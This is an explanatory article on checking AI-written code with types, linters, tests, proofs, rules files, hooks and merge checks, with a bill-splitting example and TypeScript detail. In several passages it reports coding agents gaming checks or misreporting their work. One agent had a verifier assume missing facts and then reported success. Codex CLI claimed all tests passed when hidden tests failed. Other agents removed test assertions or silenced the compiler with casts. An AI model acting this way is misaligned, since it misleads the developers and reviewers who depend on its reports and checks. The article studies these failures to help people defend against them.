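# Checking AI-Written Code with Types, Linters, Tests and Proofs

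## What each kind of check can tell you about a program

Software verification means gathering evidence that a program does what its developers intended. People gather some of it by reading the code, and tools provide the rest by analysing the program's text, running the program on chosen inputs, or checking proofs about it. No single technique is enough. *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (Black, Guttman and Okun, 2021), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends eleven techniques as a minimum, not a guide to best practice.

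AI models have made reading code a smaller part of the work. A coding agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools for reading, editing and executing code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use such agents, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the output. About half found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Half said they step in because an agent has changed more than they requested, and 41% said they often encounter agents that claim to have finished when parts are missing or broken. The sample was not representative, and the figures are based on developers' impressions rather than measured behaviour, but other accounts agree with them. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, cite a practitioner whose commits grew from a few hundred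 lines a week to between 10,000 and 20,000.

A developer who accepts such code runs two risks. The code may contain faults (mistakes that make it behave wrongly on at least one input), or it may not do what the developer asked for. Ferris and Bonilla see a partial precedent in the 1950s, when FORTRAN began to translate programs into machine code. As checking every machine instruction became less practical, programmers came to rely on early correctness proofs and standard test suites and, decades later, on fully verified compilers and random testing. The comparison is limited because a compiler translates a precise text, while an agent has to infer what an incomplete request means and may edit the tests used to check its work.

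### A function that splits a bill

Suppose a developer asks an agent for a function that splits a bill of `total` cents among `n` people, and the agent returns this Python code:

```python
def split_bill(total: int, n: int) -> list[int]:
    return [total // n] * n
```

The operator `//` divides and rounds down, so the function computes one share in whole cents and returns `n` copies of it. Splitting 100 cents among 4 people gives four shares of 25, but splitting them among 3 gives three shares of 33, which add up to 99. The function loses the remainder of the division, which can be as much as `n` − 1 cents. The software author Martin Fowler warned in 2002 that rounding makes it easy to lose pennies, and the documentation of the PHP library Money quotes his warning.

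### Checks that read the text

A type checker examines code without running it and rejects code that gives an operation the wrong kind of data. mypy, a type checker for Python, flags a program that asks the user for a number and adds 1 to the reply, because the reply arrives as text. A pass means that the tool found no such mismatch in the code it examined, but the values may still be wrong. `split_bill` passes because it takes two integers and returns a list of integers, as its first line declares. If the agent had written `total / n`, which produces fractional numbers, the type checker would have reported an error.

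Programmers can make types do more than this. *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools*, a Cambridge lecture (Khachaturov, 2026), gives the example of a network connection represented by two yes-or-no fields, "connected" and "connecting". Both fields can be true at once, which makes no sense. A single type with three permitted states removes that combination. Similarly, a type that allows only positive integers would keep `n` = 0 out of the bill splitter, but an ordinary type system has no convenient way to require that the shares add up to the total.

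A linter searches source code for listed patterns of error or bad style, again without running it. The list may include dangerous functions and suspicious parameters, and larger static analysers also trace how data moves through a program. A pass means the tool found nothing on its list. As Black and colleagues note, flaws in authentication and access control are hard for such tools to find, and almost every tool produces some false alarms, so a warning does not prove a fault either. An ordinary linter does not flag `split_bill`, because rounding down is a legitimate operation and nothing in the code shows that this particular rounding loses money.

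### Checks that run the program

A unit test calls a piece of code with a chosen input and compares the output with an expected one. Whatever supplies the right answer is called the oracle; here it is a person who has worked out that 100 cents among 4 makes 25 each:

```python
assert split_bill(100, 4) == [25, 25, 25, 25]
```

The function passes the test. If the oracle is right, this shows only that the function behaves correctly on this one input. The test executes every statement in the function, so it has 100% statement coverage. Black and colleagues recommend at least 80% but add that very high coverage guarantees little. For example, the bill splitter would have failed the same test with a 3 in place of the 4 and the expected answer changed to match. According to course notes from the University of Toronto, the programmer has to decide how many inputs are enough and which of their features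 matter, and then calculate an expected output for each.

In *Structured programming* (August 1969), Dijkstra concluded that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His reason was the number of possible inputs. Two 64-bit integers allow about 3.4 × 10^38 combinations, and tests can cover only a tiny fraction of them. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception: when the set of inputs is finite and small, a programmer can try them all. Splitting a bill of up to 100 dollars, in whole cents, among at most 20 people gives 200,020 cases, which a computer can run in seconds. The remaining difficulty is finding an oracle, a way to decide whether each output is correct, because writing out 200,020 expected answers by hand is impractical.

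A property-based test avoids this by stating a general rule instead of individual answers. The programmer describes a range of inputs, and a library such as Hypothesis, for Python, generates many of them and checks that the rule holds for each. For the bill splitter, an obvious rule is that the shares add up to the total, for any total of at least zero and any `n` of at least 1. The faulty function satisfies this rule only when `n` divides the total exactly. If the test draws `n` evenly from 1 to 10 and the total evenly from a wide range, the function passes on about 29% of inputs, and the chance that ten draws all miss the fault is about five in a million. After a failure, Hypothesis looks for a simpler input that also fails. Here it can reduce the input to one cent split between two people, each of whom pays nothing.

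A passing property-based test shows that the rule held on the generated inputs. It doesn't show that the rule holds on other inputs, or that the program is correct in ways the rule doesn't check. The example on the front page of Hypothesis tests a sorting function with two rules: the output must be in order, and it must contain the same set of values as the input. A sort that drops duplicates, turning 2, 2, 1 into 1, 2, satisfies both because a set ignores repetition. Khachaturov uses the rule that *x* + *y* equals *y* + *x*, which a function that multiplies instead of adding would also satisfy.

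Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes. It needs hardly any oracle, so it can run with little human attention. But Black and colleagues note that fuzzers typically monitor only gross behaviour. A clean run shows that none of the inputs tried caused a visible failure, not that the outputs were right. Even after a year, a fuzzer might not have reported the missing cent when `split_bill` returns three 33s, because the program doesn't crash. It would, however, find the crash at `n` = 0, where the division fails. The property-based test above misses this crash because it starts at `n` = 1.

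### Specifications and proofs

A specification is a precise statement of what the code must do, in a language that a machine can analyze. For a single function, it usually has a precondition, which callers must satisfy, and a postcondition, which the function guarantees. A proof shows that the postcondition holds for every input that meets the precondition, and a program called a verifier checks the proof. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that write verified code, treats a verified program as a combination of an implementation, a specification, and the proof material that connects them.

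Huang, Meyer and Oriol (2026), in *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification*, state the condition that a verifier of a common kind has to establish. Write *P* for the precondition, *b* for the body of the function and *Q* for the postcondition. Then

*P* ⟹ (*b* wp *Q*)

where *b* wp *Q*, the "weakest precondition", is the least demanding condition on the inputs under which *b* finishes with *Q* true. The verifier looks for a counterexample, meaning an input that satisfies *P* but not *b* wp *Q*. If there is none, the proof succeeds.

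If the precondition is that `total` is at least 0 and `n` is at least 1, and the postcondition is only that no share is negative, the weakest precondition for the faulty function reduces to `total // n` ≥ 0. This follows from the precondition, because a non-negative number divided by a positive one is never negative. The verifier accepts the function and the proof is valid, even though the code loses money.

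A better postcondition has three clauses, and each of them excludes a wrong function that the other two let through:

| Clause | Wrong function that only this clause excludes |
|---|---|
| There are exactly `n` shares | Return one share, equal to the whole bill |
| The shares add up to `total` | Return `total // n` for each person |
| No two shares differ by more than one cent | Charge the first person everything and the rest nothing |

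With the clause about the sum added, the weakest precondition for the agent's function becomes `n` × (`total // n`) = `total`, which is true only when `n` divides `total` exactly. The precondition does not imply that, so the proof fails, and splitting one cent between two people is again a counterexample.

Together the three clauses leave almost no freedom. If the smallest share is *m*, every share must be *m* or *m* + 1. If *j* people pay the extra cent, with *j* smaller than `n`, the total is `n` × *m* + *j*, and division with remainder allows only one pair of values for *m* and *j*. For 100 cents among 3 the shares must be 34, 33 and 33, which is how the library go-money splits a pound three ways. Only the choice of who pays the extra cent stays open. A correct function hands out the remainder one cent at a time:

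```python
def split_bill(total: int, n: int) -> list[int]:
    share, left_over = divmod(total, n)
    return [share + 1] * left_over + [share] * (n - left_over)
```

This version still crashes at `n` = 0. No code could meet the specification there, because a list of zero shares cannot add up to 100, so somebody has to decide how to treat that case. The stated precondition that `n` is at least 1 makes a call with zero the caller's mistake, and the verifier can check for it at every call it examines. The splitting function in the library moneylib instead tests for zero before dividing and returns a special "nothing" value. Preconditions need as much scrutiny as postconditions. Requiring `n` to divide the total, for example, would make the agent's original function provably correct again by ruling out exactly the bills on which it fails.

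A failed test is more informative than a failed proof. Huang and colleagues point out that a failed test shows that the program violates its expected result, whereas a failed proof may mean that the code or the specification is wrong, that an intermediate step is missing, or that the task is too hard for the prover. A successful proof depends on a trusted base of software, hardware and assumptions that are taken to be correct, usually including the compiler. If the compiler translates the program wrongly, the running program can behave incorrectly even though the proof about its source code is valid.

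### Defence in depth

Defence in depth is the use of several checks with different weaknesses, so that one may catch a fault that another misses. Each of the three faulty versions of the bill splitter passes at least one check and fails another. The version with `total / n` passes the unit test, because Python treats 25.0 and 25 as equal, but the type checker rejects it. The version that charges everything to the first person passes the type checker and the rule about the sum but fails the unit test. The agent's original passes the type checker and the unit test but fails the rule about the sum. A second unit test that split 200 cents among 4 people would not have helped catch the lost cent, so the protection depends on how much the checks differ in the faults they miss.

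The same thing happens in serious software. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had coding agents write security software in SPARK, a language that comes with a verifier, and the verifier proved all 49,280 proof obligations. For most of the collection, these proofs ruled out run-time errors but not wrong results. In the code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent had swapped two fields in the calculation of the encryption keys. No specification covered the order of the fields, so every proof went through. The two sides appeared to connect, but the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation. An encoder in another module was correct only for the smallest of several settings. As in the earlier example of 100 cents among 4, it passed the standard test values for that setting, but it failed those for the larger settings.

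These cases bear on a ranking in Khachaturov's lecture. He rates the reliability of code review as variable, tests as high on the paths they cover, and mathematical proof as absolute, and he advises developers to rely more on types and proofs as their tools become less reliable. The advice is reasonable where somebody can write the specification. But as he acknowledges, "absolute" applies only to what the specification covers, and in the SSH case a check that takes less effort, further up his table, found what the proofs could not. Human review also remains one of the layers of checking. When one of Philipp's agents could not complete some proofs, it told the verifier to assume the missing facts and reported success, and a human reviewer noticed.

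Each layer of checks also has to be working. Ferris and Bonilla studied a healthcare platform that an operator without formal training in software engineering built through coding agents, with tests, monitors and reviewing agents around it. One audit stopped running without producing a failure. A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned results, so it left out missing checks. Several monitors for backups confirmed intermediate steps but not that a usable backup existed. When the operator doubted a test, they deliberately recreated the failure it was meant to catch and confirmed that the test failed. For the bill splitter, this means putting `total // n` back and checking whether the test for lost cents fails, which takes a minute.

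## Rules files that coding agents read but do not always follow

A developer can also write a requirement in words and rely on the agent to follow it. Such requirements usually go in a rules file, a text file in the repository with a name such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. According to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), by dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, the agent looks for the file when a session starts and adds its content to the model's prompt, where it stays while the agent works. The model reads the rules along with the developer's request and the source code, but no program checks the finished work against them.

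The software around the model, known as the harness, carries out the commands and file edits that the model requests. A hook is a program that the harness runs at a fixed point in this process, for example before every edit. If the hook rejects an edit, the file stays unchanged and the model receives the hook's message instead of the result. A merge check runs later, usually on a server, when somebody proposes adding the change to the main version of the code. Unlike rules files, hooks and merge checks can both serve as gates, because they run regardless of what the model decides and can stop a change that fails.

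*YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) presents a hook to enforce the use of the latest release of any outside package, a requirement that developers often leave to a prompt. Before the agent can save the list of packages a project depends on, the hook looks up each one in its public registry. It blocks the edit if an entry rules out the latest release or names a package that does not exist. Without the hook, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 42 of 146 runs (29%), and OpenCode running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 54 of 139 (39%). With the hook, both agents first chose outdated versions about as often, but Claude Code ended on the latest release in 39 of 42 such runs and OpenCode in 52 of 54.

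The remaining five runs show how a gate can go wrong. In two of them, Opus declared the package in a part of the file that the hook does not read, so Sharma and colleagues overstate when they call the hook a guarantee. In another two, DeepSeek treated the suggested release as suspect, and that release was newer than its training data. In the last, Opus chose an older release for compatibility, which a rule that always demands the latest release does not allow.

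### What projects ask of agents

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) is a census of 22,854 popular and active GitHub repositories. Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file at the top level on 16 October 2026, as did 59.6% of the 89 with the most stars. The median set of instructions was 818 words long.

The most common specific subject was verifying work before declaring it done, and 49.7% of these projects had a rule about it. Rules about writing tests appeared in 48.2% of the projects, and many had both. Among files with rules about writing tests, 8.1% prohibited trivial tests and 4.9% prohibited weakening tests to make them pass. Multiplying 4.9% by 48.2% suggests that only about one in forty projects with a rules file forbids its agents to weaken tests.

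That estimate is rough. AI models sorted the statements by subject. Zarzycki classified 60 of them by hand before seeing the models' answers, and agreed with the models on the specific subject only 32 to 37% of the time. Some projects may also protect their tests by other means. The census also found that 74.0% of directives give no reason. It is still unclear whether a reason would make an agent more likely to comply.

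### A marker comment in 1,650 sessions

To measure how often an agent follows its rules file, McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, chose an instruction that is hard to misunderstand. Claude Code had to begin the body of every new or changed function with this comment:

```typescript
// @tracked
```

The comment does nothing when the program runs, and the reason given for it in the rules file was that an internal audit system required it. After each session, a script parsed the changed code and checked the first line of every function. Without a rules file, the agent wrote 1,669 functions and never added the comment, so when it did add the comment, it was responding to the rule.

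McMillan ran 1,650 sessions on two TypeScript projects with three Claude models, which gave 16,050 functions in all. Most sessions used Sonnet 4.6 on one of the projects, and there McMillan varied four features of the rules file:

| Feature | Versions compared | Functions with the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7% and 64.0% |
| Position of the rule | Five places, from top to bottom | 61.8% to 67.7% |
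| Number of files | One, two and four | 67.7%, 68.2% and 61.7% |
| Contradictory rule in another file | Absent and present | 63.7% and 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically detectable. Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, also favoured "no effect" by about 10 to 1 for length and 19 to 1 for contradiction. For position and number of files, McMillan could rule out only effects larger than about six percentage points. The length result is somewhat reassuring for developers who worry that a file of a few hundred lines is too long, but McMillan did not test files of several thousand lines.

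The task made a much larger difference. On two small tasks that needed about one function each, the agent included the marker 83% and 84% of the time. On the three larger tasks, which needed 15 to 17.5 functions on average, it included the marker 73% of the time when adding a login system, 71% when building an analytics dashboard, and 45% when reworking an existing sidebar.

Compliance also tended to fall within a session. On average, each further function went with 5.6% lower odds of a marker. The odds are the probability that the marker is present divided by the probability that it is missing, so a probability of 80% corresponds to odds of 4. If the same ratio applied at every step, fifteen steps would multiply the odds by

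0.944^15 ≈ 0.42

An agent that added the marker 80% of the time at the first function would add it about 63% of the time at the sixteenth.

McMillan warns that compliance fell early, levelled off and partly recovered late in the session, rather than declining steadily. The tasks also differed widely. The odds ratio per function was 1.005 for the login system (no detectable change), 0.955 for the sidebar and 0.831 for the dashboard. Over fifteen steps these would multiply the odds by about 1.08, 0.50 and 0.06, so the average of 0.42 is a poor guide to any particular task. The late recovery occurred largely because the agent moved on to a different kind of file. In the dashboard's component files, the share of functions with a marker fell from 98% among the first three functions of a session to 14% from the sixteenth onwards, while it stayed high throughout in page and layout files.

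McMillan had not planned to test for a decline either, but noticed it during the analysis and asks for an independent replication before anyone relies on it. The decline is unlikely to be due to chance, because the sample is large and the odds also fell on the other project and with another model, Opus 4.6. The bigger risk is that it occurs only in these few tasks.

The decline explains only some of the omissions. In 756 of 1,150 sessions the agent left out at least one marker, and in half of those the first omission came by the fourth function. After the first omission, the agent still marked 55% of the functions that followed. Even in sessions where the agent explicitly acknowledged the instruction, 28% of the functions lacked the marker.

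The exact percentages are unlikely to carry over to other settings, because each session consisted of a single request, the models are no longer current, and adding a comment is simpler than most of what projects ask for. McMillan's scoring script finds missing markers without help from the agent, so a project that needed them could enforce this rule by running a similar script before each merge and rejecting any change that lacked one.

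### An agent that obeyed the wrong rule

A rules file can also do harm because an agent follows it. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents three-step programming tasks in small repositories for payments, claims, scheduling and access control. They worked with no rules file, with a 278-word rules file, or with a neutral file of similar length that contained no checkable rule. Dhuri then scored the code with hidden tests, which the agents could not see:

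| Agent | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex CLI | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

With the rules file, three of the agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points, while Codex CLI lost almost a third of its score. The drop came from a conflict between two rules. One required the agent to implement exactly what each task asked for, and the other required an idempotency key for any operation that a caller might retry, such as a payment. The key is a label sent with a request so that the server can recognise a repeat and avoid charging somebody twice. Codex CLI wrote code that required the key even where the task didn't mention one, and the hidden tests failed because they didn't send it.

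In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex CLI reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, although fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. The tests the agent had run did all pass, but they included some it had written for its own version of the requirement.

Codex CLI's interpretation was defensible, because the rules file also told agents to choose the strictest reading of an ambiguous requirement. Dhuri wrote the file, the tasks and the hidden tests, and had not noticed the conflict beforehand. The lost points therefore reflect a disagreement about what the task required, which a better-written rule might have avoided. Still, one of the four agents read the sentence differently from the other three, and a developer could hardly have predicted that by rereading the file.

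The experiment was small. Codex CLI worked on 12 repositories, once under each condition, and lost points in six of them. The 11 steps with misleading reports come from only four repositories, because later steps built on the code from the first. The 95% interval for the loss is 11 to 53 points. Dhuri also forgot to specify a model for Codex CLI, so it ran on a different one from the one in the registered plan, and Gemini CLI ran out of credit before finishing. The experiment also could not show much benefit from the rules. Automatic checkers flagged 31 possible bugs of the kinds the rules addressed, but all were false alarms, so the rules file had no such bugs to prevent.

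In a separate part of the study, a gate blocked the few forbidden requests that agents made, whether or not they had the rules file. An error in the run script left the gate on for both groups in all runs that involved requests to a service. Because of this error, and because each group had only 15 runs at each boundary, Dhuri could not establish whether the file alone changes what agents do.

### Which instructions can become automatic checks

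An instruction can become a gate if a program can determine whether the agent has complied. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files and looked for built-in Claude Code controls that could enforce them without extra code. A permission setting can enforce "Never run npm publish" by refusing that exact command. No built-in control can enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because the controls match commands and file paths but cannot search a commit for secrets. Only about 4 to 16% of the security rules had a matching control, depending on how close the match had to be. The search method found about two thirds of the relevant rules, so the figures apply to those.

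Yan calls the rules file a "write-only channel". Two rules in it can be worded equally firmly, and the developer gets no sign that one of them needs a separate control.

More rules become checkable if a developer adds code. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, used an AI model to help extract 14,902 instructions from real rules files. At most 44.0% were explicit, practicable and verifiable from the files that an agent changes, and the share was 27.7% in a sample that a researcher checked by hand. For 4,123 instructions, a model then wrote a checking script that met the acceptance criteria. Voria and colleagues ran such scripts on coding agents' commits and found that the agents complied more often than not. However, the agents tended to follow any single instruction either consistently or hardly ever. The data somewhat exaggerate this split, because about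 a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant commit, so their compliance rate could only be 0% or 100%.

The rule "Run the linter" fails the test that Voria and colleagues apply, because the files do not show whether the agent ran it. But maintainers do not need to know this if a merge check runs the linter and rejects any change for which it reports an error. Much of the verification that projects ask agents to do before declaring work done can move into a merge check in the same way.

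*ContextCov* (2026), a system by Reshabh Sharma, turns rules files into executable checks. It checks rules about commands by intercepting the agent's actions as they happen, rules about source code by analysing the code's structure, and rules about which parts of a program may depend on which others by examining the dependency graph. An AI model judges whether the code follows rules about the meaning of a design. This check is less dependable because the model can be wrong too. Dhuri reports that compliance reached 88.3% when ContextCov's checks were used, compared with 67.0% when the same rules appeared only in the prompt.

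The difference between rules that a program can settle and rules that need judgement is easiest to see in examples:

| Instruction | Possible automatic check | What the check cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Begin every function with a marker | Parse the code and look for it | Very little |
| Never run a certain command | Refuse the command | Whether another command has the same effect |
| Run the tests before finishing | Run them again before the merge | Whether the tests are any good |
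| Never commit secrets | Scan each commit for known patterns | Whether an unfamiliar string is a secret |
| Do not weaken tests | Flag deleted or disabled checks | Whether the change was justified |
| Implement exactly what the task asks | None that works for every task | What the developer meant |

A gate can only partly enforce the rule against weakening tests. Dhuri screened 504 steps for signs of tampering and found 45 in which an agent had removed assertions (the lines in a test that compare actual with expected results) from an existing test file. No agent had disabled a test, and there were no cases where the agent's version of the tests passed while the project's original tests failed. An agent may have to remove an assertion because the task changes the behaviour it describes. A gate can block such a change until somebody has reviewed it, but it cannot determine whether the assertion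 was obsolete or the agent removed it because the code failed it.

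## Type checking AI-written TypeScript

TypeScript is JavaScript with types added. Its compiler checks the types and then removes them, leaving ordinary JavaScript for a browser or server to run. A TypeScript project therefore has a built-in check that can serve as a gate, so nobody has to write a script for it, as McMillan did for the marker comments. How many faults the check stops depends on how closely the types describe the data and on whether the agent fixes the reported errors or silences them.

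### How the compiler infers and compares types

Developers annotate some parts of a program with types, and the compiler works out the rest:

```typescript
function share(total: number, n: number) {
  return total / n;
}

const each = share(100, 3);
each.toUpperCase();   // error: numbers have no such method
share("100", 3);      // error: a string is not a number
```

The annotations declare `total` and `n` as numbers. Dividing one number by another gives a number, so the compiler infers that `share` returns a number and that `each` is also a number. It rejects the call to `toUpperCase` because that is a string method. It also rejects the last line, because the argument's type does not match the parameter's.

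However, it accepts `total / n`, which charges each person 33.33… cents. A Python type checker can report this mistake because Python has a separate type for whole numbers. *Everyday Types*, a chapter of the official TypeScript handbook, explains that JavaScript doesn't make this distinction, so `number` covers both whole numbers and fractions.

TypeScript compares objects by their fields and ignores the names of their types. In an example from TypeScript's *Structural Typing*, `Ball` and `Sphere` each have a single field, a numeric diameter, so a program can use either in place of the other. It can also use a `Tube`, which has a diameter and a length, in place of a `Ball`, but not the reverse, because a `Ball` has no length.

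A union type lists alternatives. For example, a value of type `string | null` is either text or `null`, which marks a missing value. The compiler allows an operation on such a value only if the operation is valid for every alternative, so the code has to test for `null` before it treats the value as text. In the branch where the test has ruled out `null`, the compiler narrows the type to `string`. This protection requires the `strictNullChecks` setting. Without it, the compiler accepts `null` as a value of any type.

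A program is well typed if every operation passes these comparisons. A sound type system guarantees that every value in a well-typed program matches its type when the program runs. TypeScript's designers chose not to require soundness, and its documentation describes places where the guarantee fails. For example, the compiler by default gives the first element of a list of numbers the type `number`, even though the list may be empty.

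### Ways to silence the compiler

TypeScript also has escape hatches, which let a programmer override the compiler:

| Escape hatch | Effect | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| `any` | Turns off checking for a value and everything read from it | `JSON.parse("{}").x.y.z` compiles, then crashes |
| `value as Invoice` (a cast) | Treats the value as an invoice | Nothing checks at run time that it is one |
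| `value!` | Treats the value as present | The program may crash if it is missing |
| `// @ts-ignore` | Hides type errors on the next line | It also hides errors that later edits introduce there |

TypeScript's *Any* recommends `any` for data that arrives from outside the program, where the compiler can't work out the type. But an agent that needs its code to compile can also use `any` or a cast to remove an error without fixing the mismatch behind it. The compiler rejects some implausible casts, such as `"hello" as number`, but accepts `"hello" as any as number`.

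An `any` can also enter a program without anyone writing it. Unless the project turns on `noImplicitAny`, a parameter with no annotation gets this type when the compiler can't infer a more specific one. *Dynamic Program Slices Change How Developers Diagnose Gradual Run-Time Type Errors* (2025) includes a small program in which such a parameter lets a string through where a number is expected. The string is "2000" written with letter Os, and the program goes wrong only when it multiplies the value, several function calls away from the mistake.

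Agents appear to use escape hatches more than people do. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 pull requests (proposed changes) from coding agents with 269 from people, all of which involved types. Agents added `any` an average of 2.16 times per request, compared with 0.24 times for people. They also used more casts and more `!` operators. Differences in the size of the requests may explain some of the gap, because the counts are per request, not per line. The agents date from 2025, and they differed from one another. GitHub Copilot, for example, removed `any` more often than it added it.

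Lee and colleagues also report that maintainers accepted 45.8% of the agents' requests and only 25.3% of the people's, and suggest that type problems may be slipping through review. But maintainers also rejected 42.6% of the agents' requests and only 2.6% of the people's, which leaves 72% of the people's requests without a decision. Among requests with a decision, maintainers accepted about 52% of the agents' and 91% of the people's.

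A project can use a linter to forbid most escape hatches. A reviewer can also search a change for them, which is easier than looking for a mismatch that could be anywhere in the code.

### Turning a logical mistake into a compile error

Suppose a shop stores every invoice with a yes-or-no field called `paid`. An agent writes code that refunds cancelled orders but forgets to look at this field. The code compiles, and customers who never paid receive money. Separate types for paid and unpaid invoices prevent this:

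```typescript
type UnpaidInvoice = { status: "unpaid"; id: string; total: number };
type PaidInvoice   = { status: "paid";   id: string; total: number };
type Invoice = UnpaidInvoice | PaidInvoice;

function refund(invoice: PaidInvoice) { /* send the money back */ }

function cancelOrder(invoice: Invoice) {
  refund(invoice);      // error: the invoice may be unpaid
  if (invoice.status === "paid") {
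    refund(invoice);    // accepted
  }
}
```

The first call fails because `Invoice` includes unpaid invoices and `refund` accepts only paid ones. Inside the `if`, the compiler narrows the type to `PaidInvoice`, so the second call passes. Without the `status` field, the two types would have identical fields, and the compiler would treat them as interchangeable, like the ball and the sphere.

The types reduce the number of places where code can treat an unpaid invoice as paid. A reviewer can check the few lines that mark an invoice as paid, and any casts, instead of every call to `refund`. Those lines still need review because the types don't guarantee that anybody has paid. Code that sets `status` to "paid" before the money arrives still compiles, as does `refund(invoice as PaidInvoice)`.

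The same technique helps when an agent extends existing code. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for adding formal checks to AI-assisted programming, describes an online shop where a model's edits add new order statuses, "shipped" and "cancelled". Other parts of the program may still handle only the old ones. To catch this, a programmer can end each list of cases with a branch that accepts only the type `never`, which has no values. If the earlier branches cover every status, none can reach the last branch and the code compiles. Otherwise, the compiler reports an error at each place that has to change.

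### Blocking type errors while the model writes

A compiler normally checks code after the model has written it. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that checks types while the model is writing. The paper found that 94% of the compile errors in TypeScript code from six models were type errors and 6% were syntax errors, such as a missing bracket. Earlier methods could block only the syntax errors.

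A model writes a program as a series of tokens, which are short pieces of text. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software that runs the model draws one accordingly. Type-constrained decoding tests the token before adding it to the program. Write *s* for the program so far, *t* for the new token and *L* for the set of well-typed programs. The token is acceptable if

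there is some text *s′* for which *s* *t* *s′* ∈ *L*

The software accepts a token only if the program can still be finished without a type error. Otherwise, it sets the token's probability to zero and draws again. An ordinary compiler can't perform this test because it checks complete programs. Mündler and colleagues therefore built a parser that tracks which variables exist and their types, and a search that finds which types the code can still reach.

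In one example, the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` expects a string. Without type checking during generation, CodeLlama 34B continued with `, 10)`, which causes a type error. The type-checking software starts from `number` and searches the available operations for a way to get a string. It finds the `toString` method, so it blocks `, 10)` and allows `.toString()`. The model then generated `.toString()` and completed the program correctly.

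The models were Gemma 2 (with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters), DeepSeek Coder 33B, CodeLlama 34B and Qwen2.5 32B. They worked on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises with unit tests. When the models wrote functions from scratch, the number of programs that failed to compile fell from 540 to 211 out of 6,120. Blocking only syntax errors would have prevented at most 48 of the 540 failures.

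The share of programs that passed the unit tests improved much less, by an average of 3.5% relative to its earlier level. For Qwen2.5 on HumanEval, it rose from 79.6% to 81.8%. The relative gain was 5.0% for translating Python into TypeScript and 37.0% for repairing programs that didn't compile. The median time per function rose by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP.

The comparison behind these gains favours constrained decoding. The parser covers only part of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without constraints and used constrained decoding only for a second attempt at the failures. The unconstrained method got no second attempt, though some of the failed programs might have succeeded with one.

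### The re-test

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, ran the same software on the same six models but constrained every program from its first token. They compared the results with programs that the models wrote freely and the compiler checked only at the end. These are the shares that passed all unit tests on HumanEval, at the least random of three settings and averaged over ten runs:

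| Model | Constrained | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 32.0% | 35.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.5% | 58.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 67.6% | 70.4% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.0% | 74.8% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 46.5% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.3% | 82.3% |

Across both benchmarks and all three settings, unconstrained generation did better in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the other two showed no significant difference. At the setting in the table, constrained programs compiled no more often than unconstrained ones for four of the six models. One reason is that constrained generation more often ran out of time or tokens and left a program unfinished. This happened in 6.4% of Gemma 2 2B's constrained attempts, compared with 0.1% of its unconstrained ones.

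Biagiola and colleagues attribute the loss to a mismatch between the model and the constrainer, the software that blocks tokens. The constrainer rejects some valid programs, including any that call a function before defining it, which TypeScript allows and models often do. Without the constrainer, Gemma 2 2B wrote 4,231 programs that compiled. The constrainer would have rejected 982 of them, or 23%.

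In one exercise, a model began a call to `isPalindrome`, a function it had not yet defined. The constraint blocked the undefined name after `is`, so the model completed it as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is "not a number". The finished program was well typed but wrong. In other cases, the model repeated the same text until it ran out of time.

Two more experiments support this explanation. In the first, extra training rewarded models for writing programs that the constrainer accepts. On HumanEval, Qwen2.5's constrained score rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, which closed about half the gap. Gemma 2 2B's gap almost disappeared, but mostly because its unconstrained score fell.

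The second experiment used TOML, a simple configuration file format for which a constrainer can accept every valid document. This constrainer raised the share of exactly correct documents from 31.3% to 48.1% for Gemma 2 2B and from 40.3% to 41.3% for Qwen2.5. The newer Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B scored 62.5% with or without it. Biagiola and colleagues then forbade the optional space before an equals sign. Any TOML document can be written without that space, but Qwen3-Coder-Next's score fell to 1.9%.

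For most developers, then, it is best to run the type checker after the model has written the code. The agent can run the compiler, read the errors and try again. Results from Mündler and colleagues suggest that this works well for all but the weakest models. They gave models 292 programs that did not compile, along with the error messages. In one unconstrained attempt, Qwen2.5 got 256 of them to compile, while Gemma 2 2B got only 98. The compiler should then run again as a merge check that fails on any type error, because by default TypeScript produces JavaScript even from code with type errors.

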